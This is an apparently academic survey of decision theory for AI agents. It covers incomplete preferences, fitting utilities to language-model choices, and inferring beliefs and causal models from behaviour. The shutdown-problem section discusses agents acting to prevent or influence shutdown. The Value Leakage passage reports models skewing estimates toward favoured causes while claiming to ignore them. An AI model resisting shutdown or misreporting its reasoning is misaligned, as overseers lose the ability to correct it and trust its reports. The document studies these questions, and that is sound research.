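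This objection has some force against Thornley's policy as a requirement of rationality. But the coherence argument depends on a prediction that capable systems won't use such a policy, and separability doesn't support that prediction. A developer can have the agent keep a list of the options it has declined. The policy prevents losses and never requires the agent to act against its preferences, so the selection for competence that supports the avoidance premise would also favour the policy. The policy does make the agent harder to model, because an observer who sees only the choice between B and A-minus will not know why the agent always takes B.

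### Whether agents would fill in their own gaps

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. They treat such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Their example is two people who share a pizza and assign these utilities to the toppings:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

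John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, however, so they can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes, at random and in the right proportions. Suppose that on 30 occasions out of 100 they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on another 60 they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. If John never uses his veto and David uses his half the time, 30 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 30 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The expected number of anchovy pizzas doesn't change, so the net effect is to turn 30 mushroom pizzas into pepperoni. John and David each gain 30 units of utility.

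The trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either, provided all the relevant trades have some chance of occurring. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the only preferences an agent has no reason to revise are those that a single utility function can represent. They acknowledge some gaps in the argument, which assumes that the committee members have the same beliefs about which trades will come up, and that they look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade.

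Thornley's reply focuses on this last assumption. An agent that looks ahead can follow Thornley's *Caprice Rule*, which forbids a series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. If John and David know that a pepperoni offer will follow, they accept anchovy without any contract. Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which offers will follow. But the rule still applies if they can estimate the chances. If the chance of a pepperoni offer is 50 per cent, accepting anchovy and then pepperoni if offered gives John an expected utility of 2, the same as mushroom, and gives David 2.5, compared with 1 for mushroom. The rule therefore forbids keeping mushroom. If the chance were only 30 per cent, John's expected utility from this plan would fall to 1.6, and the rule would allow either choice.

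An agent that can't look ahead may lose out, but it also won't notice what it has lost, so it has no reason to change itself. The pressure would have to come from outside, from a designer or a training process that tracks results over many trades. Thornley points out that even then, filling a gap helps only if some patterns of offers are more common than others. Suppose half of all situations penalise choosing A over B and the other half penalise choosing B over A. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of a penalty is

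$$0.5p+0.5(1-p)=0.5,$$

whatever $p$ is, so there is nothing to gain by giving it a preference. Real training environments are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. Training may therefore remove gaps that developers want to keep, and Thornley accepts that it might.

Gaps might also disappear as the agent makes choices, since under Thornley's policy each arbitrary choice rules out some later ones. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows all the choices it might face, because it is only carrying out a plan that it chose freely at the start. Some gaps may close if options it had never considered appear later. But Petersen proves that if the agent's options fall into separate groups, with comparisons possible only within a group, its choice stays open between at least one option from each group. The two-team agent's options don't fall into such groups, because it can compare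 holding with merging a 90 per cent patch, and a 90 per cent patch with a 70 per cent patch, but not holding with merging the 70 per cent patch.

### Opaque sweetening

Philosophers disagree about what an agent with gaps in its preferences should do when it can't see which option is which. Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes gets the instruction "merge the 70 per cent patch" and which gets "hold". The agent must pick an envelope and follow the instruction inside. Picking the left envelope also saves computing time worth 0.01.

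According to *Stochastic Dominance*, the agent should pick the left envelope, because both envelopes give an even chance of merging or holding and the left one adds a bonus either way. *Statewise Maximality* permits either envelope. If the left one contains "merge", the agent can't rank merging with the bonus against holding, and if it contains "hold", the agent can't rank holding with the bonus against merging. However the coin landed, then, the agent wouldn't prefer what is in the left envelope, and it seems odd to require it to prefer that envelope just because it hasn't looked inside.

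*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues for the left envelope. Its argument uses transitivity, the sure-thing principle, and the claim that only the probabilities of outcomes matter when the agent can compare all of them. We can see how these premises might settle the case by adding an outcome that the agent can compare with both merging and holding, such as "service breaks", which is worse than either. Suppose there are three equally likely events, and write (merge, hold, break) for the act that gives those results in that order. Swapping two results that the agent can compare makes no difference to it, so it is indifferent between each act in this series and the next:

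- (merge, hold, break)
- (break, hold, merge)
- (hold, break, merge)
- (hold, merge, break)

By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between the first act and the last. Both acts give the same outcome on the third event, so by the sure-thing principle the agent is indifferent between "merge, then hold" and "hold, then merge" on the other two events, which serve as a fair coin. Without the bonus, the envelopes are therefore equally good, and the bonus makes the left one better.

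Representing the agent by a set of utility functions gives the same answer. The left envelope has a higher expected utility than the right one by both teams' functions, 0.66 to 0.65 by one and 0.76 to 0.75 by the other. Over many such choices, an agent that picked envelopes arbitrarily would merge and hold about as often as one that always picked the left, but it would end up with less computing time.

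### Designing systems with incomplete preferences

Thornley's interest in gaps comes from the *shutdown problem*, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and is otherwise useful. Benavoli and colleagues summarise Thornley's proof that this is hard to achieve with ordinary preferences. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer either that the button is pressed or that it stays unpressed, and will then try to bring about the outcome it prefers.

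Thornley proposes an agent that can compare two futures only if it shuts down at the same time in both. Such a coding agent would prefer a working fix to a broken service if it was going to shut down at noon either way. But it would have no preference between shutting down at noon and at midnight, so it would have no reason to use resources to delay the shutdown. If it were instead indifferent between the two, a slightly better fix in the midnight future would give it a reason to stay on. Thornley adds further conditions for choices under uncertainty.

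Wentworth objects that a gap in the agent's initial preferences may not protect people later. Suppose the agent arbitrarily chooses a plan that ends with the button unpressed over one that ends with it pressed. To carry out that plan, it may stop people from pressing the button. Dynamic Strong Maximality doesn't rule this out by itself, so the design's safety depends on Thornley's other conditions.

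Benavoli and colleagues defend incompleteness for a different reason, which concerns the preferences of the people an AI system learns from. Developers often train language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and usually require a choice. Suppose a reviewer shares both teams' concerns and can't rank holding against merging a patch with a 72 per cent chance of being sound. If forced to choose, the reviewer gives the first team's utilities some weight $w$ and the second team's $1-w$. Merging is better by 0.12 on the first function and worse by 0.08 on the second, so the reviewer merges whenever

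$$0.12w-0.08(1-w)>0,\quad\text{that is, when } w>0.4.$$

If $w$ varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reviewer will merge about 84 per cent of the time and hold otherwise. A system that assumes complete preferences will treat those reversals as mistakes.

In the *assistance game*, an AI system tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is, and can either act or defer to the person. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system never does best by deferring if it is certain about the person's utilities and thinks the person makes mistakes. Forcing reviewers to choose between options they can't compare can therefore make a sensible reviewer look like someone the system should overrule. If reviewers can answer "I can't compare these", and the system represents their preferences with several utility functions, deferring to a rational person is never worse than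 the alternatives. This is a good reason to collect such answers, whatever preferences the system itself should have.

Benavoli and colleagues would drop the continuity axiom for shutdown. Their system ranks options first by whether they comply with the operator's shutdown instruction, and uses the task only to break ties, so no amount of useful work can outweigh disobeying the instruction. Ties are common in their model because each option determines with certainty whether the system shuts down. A deployed agent would usually face small differences in the probability of compliance. If merging a patch rather than holding it raised the probability of a failed shutdown by even one in a billion, the agent would hold it, however valuable the fix. A designer could avoid this by treating very small differences as ties, but these ties would not be transitive, since many negligible differences can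 add up to a large one.

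## Testing whether a language model's choices fit a utility function

Language models are unusually easy to test against expected-utility theory. A researcher can give a model thousands of choices in separate conversations, so that it can't see its earlier answers and try to be consistent with them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) describes a procedure for turning such choices into a utility function.

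### From pairwise choices to utilities

Mazeika and colleagues first wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Their program shows the model two of them, labelled A and B, and the model must answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the program asks about a random selection, fits provisional utilities, and then concentrates on pairs with similar estimated utilities and on outcomes it has seldom compared. It presents each pair in both orders, because models often favour one letter, and usually repeats each question ten times.

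To test whether wording also affected the utilities, Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and option labels, rephrased the questions, and inserted them into software-engineering logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

Because the answers still vary, the next step is to fit a *random-utility model*, in which an outcome's utility fluctuates from one choice to the next. In the *Thurstonian* version, the utility of each outcome $x$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher draw. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The language model then picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

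$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, this is $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$, or about 0.76.

Suppose the coding agent picks "nothing ships" over "service breaks" 76 per cent of the time, and "fix works" over "nothing ships" equally often. With all variances fixed at 1, the means are 0 for "service breaks", 1 for "nothing ships" and 2 for "fix works". The model then predicts that the agent picks "fix works" over "service breaks" with probability $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)$, or about 92 per cent. If the agent does so only 70 per cent of the time, these utilities don't fit its choices.

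With hundreds of outcomes, the researcher fits the utilities to some of the pairs and checks how well they predict the model's choices on the rest. Mazeika and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. This tests only the ranking of outcomes, because changing the distances between utilities would not change the score if the order stayed the same.

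### Consistency in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues applied this procedure to 18 open-source and five proprietary models. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better in larger models, which also produced fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of triples were cycles. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

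This is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but the list of outcomes makes the test fairly easy to pass. Cycles are more likely among outcomes that are close in value, and most triples drawn from the list contain at least one lopsided comparison, like the one between the kayak and the asteroid.

Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. But forced choices would hide any preferential gaps. On close pairs, GPT-4o often chose "A" whichever outcome had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose "B". Averaging over both orders turns either tendency into a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the models express indifference by favoring one letter, since utilities fit much better after the averaging. But averaging would cancel a preference for one letter whatever its cause, so the better fit doesn't distinguish indifference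 from a preferential gap or a plain habit. Adding Savage's tiny bonus to one outcome could help distinguish them, since an indifferent model should then choose that outcome in both orders.

Fitted utilities need careful interpretation even when they rank the outcomes correctly. Mazeika and colleagues estimate how a model trades lives in one country against lives in another by fitting a curve $a\ln N+b$ to the utility of saving $N$ people in each. They conclude that GPT-4o would exchange roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Suppose the curves for two countries both have $a=0.5$ and differ by 1.15 in $b$. The exchange rate is then $e^{1.15/0.5}$, or about ten to one. With unit variances, the same gap means that the model picks the favoured country about 79 per cent of the time when the numbers of lives are equal. This moderate preference produces a large exchange rate because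 the fitted utility grows with the logarithm of $N$.

### What averaging can hide

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity on closer comparisons. They asked five models which of two acts was worse, each breaking a different one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical safety. Each model compared all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which made 12 complete sets of pairs per model and 60 in total. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model's output distribution, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

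They checked each set against three standards. In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking of the principles agreed with the more probable answer on every pair. Only eight sets had a ranking that the model followed with a probability of at least 90 per cent on every pair. Thirteen sets met the third standard, which allows the model to draw a different ranking each time it answers. This standard can still be strict. If a model always judges $x$ worse than $y$ and $y$ worse than $z$, every ranking it draws must put $x$ above $z$, so it must always judge $x$ worse than $z$ too.

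Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok ranked harm to people's physical safety as the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model. Ten of its 12 sets each fitted some ranking, but only three of its six levels of severity gave the same result in both orders.

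When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, most of these problems disappeared. Four of the five models now had a transitive ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Gemini's averaged answers even fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did. The following made-up frequencies for the coding agent show how this can happen:

| | Original order | Reversed order | Average |
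|---|---|---|---|
| Picks testing over holding | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Picks holding over merging | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Picks testing over merging | 40% | 80% | 60% |

In the original order, the agent tends to pick testing over holding, holding over merging, and merging over testing. In the reversed order, it tends to make the opposite choice in each pair. The averages across the two orders rank testing first, holding second and merging last, although the agent doesn't follow that ranking in either order.

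Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders before they look for cycles, so their rate of under 1 per cent could leave out cycles of this kind. A researcher should therefore test each order and wording separately before combining the results. Wasson and colleagues ran every model with its reasoning switched off, so it remains open whether models that reason before answering would do better.

### Lotteries and independence

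Testing independence requires lotteries, because pairwise choices between certain outcomes can't test it, however well a utility function fits them. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, fitted a utility to each as if it were another outcome, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's prizes. The mean difference shrank as models got larger. It also shrank with model size when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election should be roughly the average of the utilities of victories by the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. Across models, the size of the error had a correlation of about −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. More capable models therefore tended to have smaller errors, but even the best may not satisfy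 independence.

A coherent agent can also fail this test. The coding agent is indifferent between "nothing ships" and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of "fix works" and a 30 per cent chance of "service breaks". If "nothing ships" has a fitted mean of 1, the lottery should too. But using the earlier means of 2 for "fix works" and 0 for "service breaks", the lottery's expected value is 1.4. The error is 0.4 even though the agent obeys all four axioms, because the Thurstonian scale measures how reliably the agent tells outcomes apart, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale measures what risks it will take. The axioms don't require these scales to agree. A small error is encouraging, but a large one doesn't show that independence fails.

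A more direct test mixes two options with the same third option, as Allais did, and checks whether the preference changes. Random variation complicates this test as well. Suppose the coding agent chooses between "nothing ships", worth 0.7, and a lottery with an 80 per cent chance of "fix works", worth 0.8. If a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the difference in expected utility, the agent picks the lottery 84 per cent of the time. If we then mix each option with a 90 per cent chance of "service breaks", the difference falls to 0.01, and the agent picks the lottery only 54 per cent of the time. The underlying utilities still satisfy independence exactly, even though the preference appears to weaken.

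*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) reviews several models of such variation. One adds an independent error to the expected utility of each lottery, as in this example. Another lets the whole utility function vary from choice to choice. Each of those functions obeys independence, so the mixing should leave the 84 per cent unchanged. The same drop in frequency would therefore refute the second model and support the first. One way to avoid this problem is to vary a probability in one of the lotteries until the agent picks each option half the time. An error that is equally likely to go either way doesn't move that point, and under independence mixing doesn't either.

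Mazeika and colleagues also tested choices over time. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which each of two starting points could lead to a good or a bad ending. In one, the chance of the good ending was 70 per cent from the first starting point and 20 per cent from the second. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting points by their likely endings, as the Bellman equation requires. GPT-4o's choices between money now and more money later closely fitted a *hyperbolic* discount curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose a payment in $n$ months is worth $1/(1+0.1n)$ of its amount. An agent with this curve takes $1,000 now over $1,080 next month, but prefers $1,080 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If it applies the same curve a year later, it will reverse that second choice, which violates dynamic consistency.

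### Risk, framing and reasoning

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether several families of models satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. Tak and colleagues then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When it chose between a sure payment and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded the payment. Its fitted utility was close to linear in money, and it gave probabilities nearly their stated weight.

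An agent that calculates expected winnings and picks the option with the larger value satisfies all four axioms, so the result may largely reflect better arithmetic. It doesn't show how the model would weigh a broken service against a delayed fix, where it has no amounts to multiply.

The same model strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 per cent chance of winning to one with unknown odds. It may just have thought the unknown odds were worse than even. But if it still preferred the known odds after the experimenters swapped the winning and losing colours, its choices would violate Savage's axioms. Prompts also had a large effect. When told to feel fear, the model almost never gambled, even on very favourable terms. A utility function that fits a model under one prompt may therefore not fit it under another.

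The choices of an earlier generation of models fit a utility function less well. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic questions from psychology to 12 models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. In one, a person who has just received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a paired question, the person has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the safe option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves them with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first case and the gamble in the second, which is inconsistent with any utility function over final amounts.

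Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On questions about beliefs, however, larger and newer models gave more rational answers. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like. The questions are also famous, so a model may have learned the usual answers from its training text. Telling the models to act as rational investors who use expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational.

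In Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the options are investments with a stated average return and standard deviation. One might return 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, and another 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20. Suppose a model values an investment at its average return minus $k$ times its variance. It will choose the safer one if

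$$0.05-0.01k>0.12-0.04k,$$

that is, if $k$ is above about 2.3. All 12 models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so customers of different companies would end up with different portfolios. As a check on the method, they trained an open model to have a risk attitude they had chosen in advance, and its choices matched the target closely.

The experimenters also scored the models on six conditions. The models did almost perfectly on transitivity, continuity, and preferring a higher return at the same risk. They did worst when the experimenters moved an option to another place in the menu or added a third option that was plainly inferior. These changes mostly affected how strongly a model favoured an option, so they altered its choice only when it favoured the options almost equally.

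Two of the six scores have misleading names. "Completeness" here measures how much probability the model gives to answers on the menu, so a model that can't compare A with B still gets a perfect score if it always replies with one of the letters. "Independence of irrelevant alternatives" concerns the effect of adding an option to the menu. It is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which none of the six scores tests.

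### Whether preferred outcomes make a model try harder

A utility function is most useful if it predicts what a system will do outside the questionnaire used to fit it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this by offering models the outcomes they seemed to prefer. Zhou and Ackerman first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, over four kinds of outcome: saving members of different religions, saving animals of different species, saving people in different countries, and enacting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and kind of outcome.

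Most of the rankings were sensible, with more lives above fewer and elephants above cockroaches. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, notes that the models also ranked atheists and Muslims well above Christians. Users would have reason to worry if such rankings guided a model's work.

Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better, without seeing the promise. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in ties.

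Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt to check that the models could do better work and that the judges would notice the improvement. The table leaves out ties.

| Version whose wins are counted | Compared with | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to try as hard as possible | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
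| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for preferred outcomes runs from 48.7 to 53.6, so offering them may have a small effect, but one far smaller than that of urging the models to try harder. Urging them clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while offering a preferred outcome clearly improved it in none.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether they had missed an effect. Larger gaps in utility didn't produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. The models also had room to improve, since their essays for preferred outcomes were no better than their ordinary essays, and the urging had produced better ones. They conclude that the fitted preferences don't act as incentives, and that a troubling ranking doesn't necessarily indicate dangerous goals.

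An expected-utility maximiser might behave like this, but not because effort has no disutility for it. If that were so, it would already do its best for any outcome better than nothing, however low in its ranking, and urging it on wouldn't have helped. The model might not have believed that the sponsor existed, and so had no reason to work harder. The promise could affect the writing, since the work was worse for harmful causes, but a model trained to avoid such causes might react to the words without believing them. A model might also care more about doing the task as asked than about anything a sponsor would fund. A utility function over histories could represent that preference, but it wouldn't be the function fitted to the pairwise choices.

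### Where preferences do show up

Other experiments suggest that whether a model's preferences predict its behaviour depends on the behaviour tested. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured how five models ranked 72 entities and then asked them, in separate conversations, which of two a user should donate to. The advice closely followed the rankings, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low.

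Preferences predicted the models' effort less consistently than their advice. When correct answers to reading questions would supposedly earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear pattern. On longer agentic tasks, preferences had no detectable effect. The strong correlations for advice are less surprising than they look, because asking which charity a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers.

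The best evidence on the other side comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). *Value Leakage* asked models for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that favoured the good cause. Claude models often kept revising a figure until it crossed the threshold, while stating that they were ignoring the donation. In a smaller exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

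This conflicts less directly with Zhou and Ackerman's result than it may seem to, because the experiments differed. In the bet, the model's estimate alone determined which cause got the money, so the model only had to pick a different number. In the writing competition, it had to produce better work for an uncertain chance of winning. The causes in the bet were also plainly good or bad, like the harmful causes that did affect the writing. Zhou and Ackerman tested no Claude models. The transfer experiment is harder to reconcile with their result and deserves a larger follow-up.

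Utilities fitted to one set of choices may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers about how to divide payoffs, then uses them to predict the same models' moves in the final round of a game, when there are no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had more success by starting from the decisions they wanted to explain. From models' own medical decisions, they inferred how the models weigh missed diagnoses against false alarms, and the inferred weights described those decisions much better than the weights the models stated. For the coding agent, that means fitting its utilities to decisions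 about patches rather than to its opinions on unrelated subjects.

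## Testing whether an AI system's actions fit its beliefs

If an observer knows the coding agent's utilities, the agent's decisions about patches also reveal its beliefs. Suppose the agent's earlier choices between lotteries showed that it gives "nothing ships" a utility of 0.7, on a scale from 0 for "service breaks" to 1 for "fix works". The operator wants to know how likely the agent thinks a patch is to be sound, without relying on what the agent says when asked.

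### Finding the switch point

The operator tells the agent that, with probability $a$, someone has replaced the patch with one that is certainly sound. If the agent gives the original patch a probability $p$ of being sound, merging has an expected utility of

$$a+(1-a)p.$$

The operator tries different values of $a$ in separate conversations and notes where the agent switches from holding to merging. Suppose this happens at $a=0.25$. Merging and holding are equally good at that point, so $0.25+0.75p=0.7$, which gives $p=0.6$.

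A real agent may not switch at exactly the right point. If the expected utility of each choice, by the agent's own beliefs, is within 0.03 of the best available, then merging is worth between 0.67 and 0.73 at the switch, and $p$ is between 0.56 and 0.64. The estimate of $p$ also depends on the agent believing the replacement probabilities the operator states. If it privately halves them, a switch at a stated probability of 0.25 means that $p$ is about 0.66.

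### Separating beliefs from goals

If the operator doesn't know the utility of "nothing ships", the switch at 0.25 shows only that this utility equals $0.25+0.75p$. A belief of 0.4 with a utility of 0.55 fits as well as a belief of 0.6 with a utility of 0.7. Both pairs also predict the same choice at every other value of $a$, so repeating the experiment more carefully won't distinguish them.

A different experiment can separate these two pairs. The operator replaces the patch with one that has a known 60 per cent chance of being sound. An agent with a utility of 0.55 for "nothing ships" will merge it, and an agent with a utility of 0.7 will hold it. Because the operator has supplied the probability, the agent's belief about the original patch no longer matters. The experiment requires the agent to accept the stated figure and to assign each outcome the same utility in every state.

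Without assumptions like these, an observer can't separate an agent's beliefs from its goals by watching its behaviour. As with models A and B earlier, the observer can offset a change in the agent's probabilities by rescaling its utilities in each state. Showing the agent new evidence doesn't help if both models assign that evidence the same probability in each state, because conditioning then multiplies both sets of probabilities by the same factors. The observer therefore has to restrict the possible utilities, beliefs or both to infer either one from behaviour.

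Even an observer who knows an agent's utility may not be able to predict its choices in a new environment. In a medical example from Bellot and colleagues, a drug has fixed everyone's blood pressure, and the system must choose between two treatments. An observer can infer from the original patients' data only that the system expects the second treatment's average score minus the first's to be between −0.4 and 0.8, so it could prefer either one.

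This range would be narrower if more of the original patients already had the blood pressure that the drug produces. In the example, 40 per cent did. If more than two-thirds had, and the treatments had worked equally well among them, the observer could have ruled out the first treatment.

### Extracting a causal model

An observer can learn much more from an agent that chooses well in many altered environments. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that such an agent's choices determine a *causal model* of its environment. This is a graph with arrows from causes to their direct effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Unlike a list of correlations, it predicts the effects of changing a variable.

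Suppose faulty patches often use an outdated library, and the coding agent hasn't seen whether the current patch does. The operator tells the agent that someone has removed the library from the patch and repeats the switch-point test, then tests it again after saying that someone has added the library. If the agent switches at 0.1 after the removal and at 0.4 after the addition, its probabilities for "sound" are 2/3 and 1/2, so it acts as if the library causes faults. If it switches at 0.25 both times, it treats the library only as a sign of something else, such as hurried work.

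Richens and Everitt's proof repeats this trick for every relevant variable. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The observer knows the utility function, and the best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent's decision doesn't change any of the other variables that affect its utility.
- The agent knows which change someone has made to the environment, and its expected utility is always within $\delta$ of the best possible. This must hold for every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention resets a variable, either to a fixed value or by a rule that uses only its current value, or hides one of the agent's observations.

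If $\delta=0$, the agent's policies determine the exact causal graph and probabilities for everything that influences its utility, including variables the agent never observes. If $\delta$ is small, the error in each probability is at most $\gamma(\delta)$, which is zero at $\delta=0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$, and the observer may miss some weak causal links. The theorem also allows for rare exceptions, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average, because an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to respond to it.

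The second condition excludes most agents that act over many steps. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a similar result without this condition, which covers agents such as a factory robot that moves things around as it works. The third condition is harder to satisfy. A coding agent, for example, might cope well with changes to libraries but badly with changes to the compiler. Richens and Everitt expect that such an agent would still reveal part of its environment's causal structure.

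### Extracting transition probabilities

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a wide range of goals instead of altered environments. Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. An observer can give the agent a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

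Suppose that for every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If the agent's policy isn't random and $n$ is greater than 1, an algorithm can query the policy and estimate each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Suppose that restarting a stalled service works 90 per cent of the time. If the agent's failure rate $\delta$ is 0.1 on goals of depth up to 101, the error is at most about 0.045. With a failure rate of 0.9 at the same depth, the bound rises to about 0.13, but it falls back to 0.045 if the agent can handle goals of depth up to 901. An agent that usually fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

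The observer again looks for a switch point. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve if at most $k$ of the next 20 restarts work or if more than $k$ do, and the agent's first action commits it to one of these options. If the true success rate is 0.9, the best choice is "more than 17" when $k=17$ and "at most 18" when $k=18$. A switch between these values suggests a success rate of about 0.85 to 0.9, and longer sequences give a finer estimate.

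Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next state, even perfect choices don't usefully limit what the transition probabilities could be, so recovering them requires longer-term goals. Rare transitions are also hard to recover. An error of 0.01 matters little for a transition with a probability of 0.5, but a transition with a probability of 0.001 could be missing from the model altogether.

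The researchers tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method can tolerate some failures, at least in a small environment.

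Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below 1/2. With goals of depth up to $2n+1$, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For the restart example, with $\delta=0.1$ and $n=100$, this is about 0.054. The limit of 1/2 is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that if an agent doesn't randomise, an observer can recover its probabilities using goals with only two alternative sequences. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than in the original theorem.

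The same bound holds when the agent can't see the full state, even if every state looks identical to it. This is less impressive than it sounds because the goals concern the hidden states and nothing penalises delay. After the first action, the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may achieve a goal without finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it could choose perfectly without knowing the hidden transition probabilities.

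### What an extracted model shows about the agent

Neither theorem shows that the system consults an internal model when it chooses actions. A huge table listing a good action for every goal and history would satisfy the conditions of the 2025 theorem, and an observer could extract the transition probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues accept that their result does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. Levine makes the same point about the causal theorem.

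Unlike Savage's theorem, both extraction theorems assume that the agent actually succeeds, so the model they recover describes the real environment. A policy that succeeds so widely must contain that information in some form. An observer can also fit utilities and beliefs to an agent that acts at random, but that fit is no evidence that the agent has learned anything.

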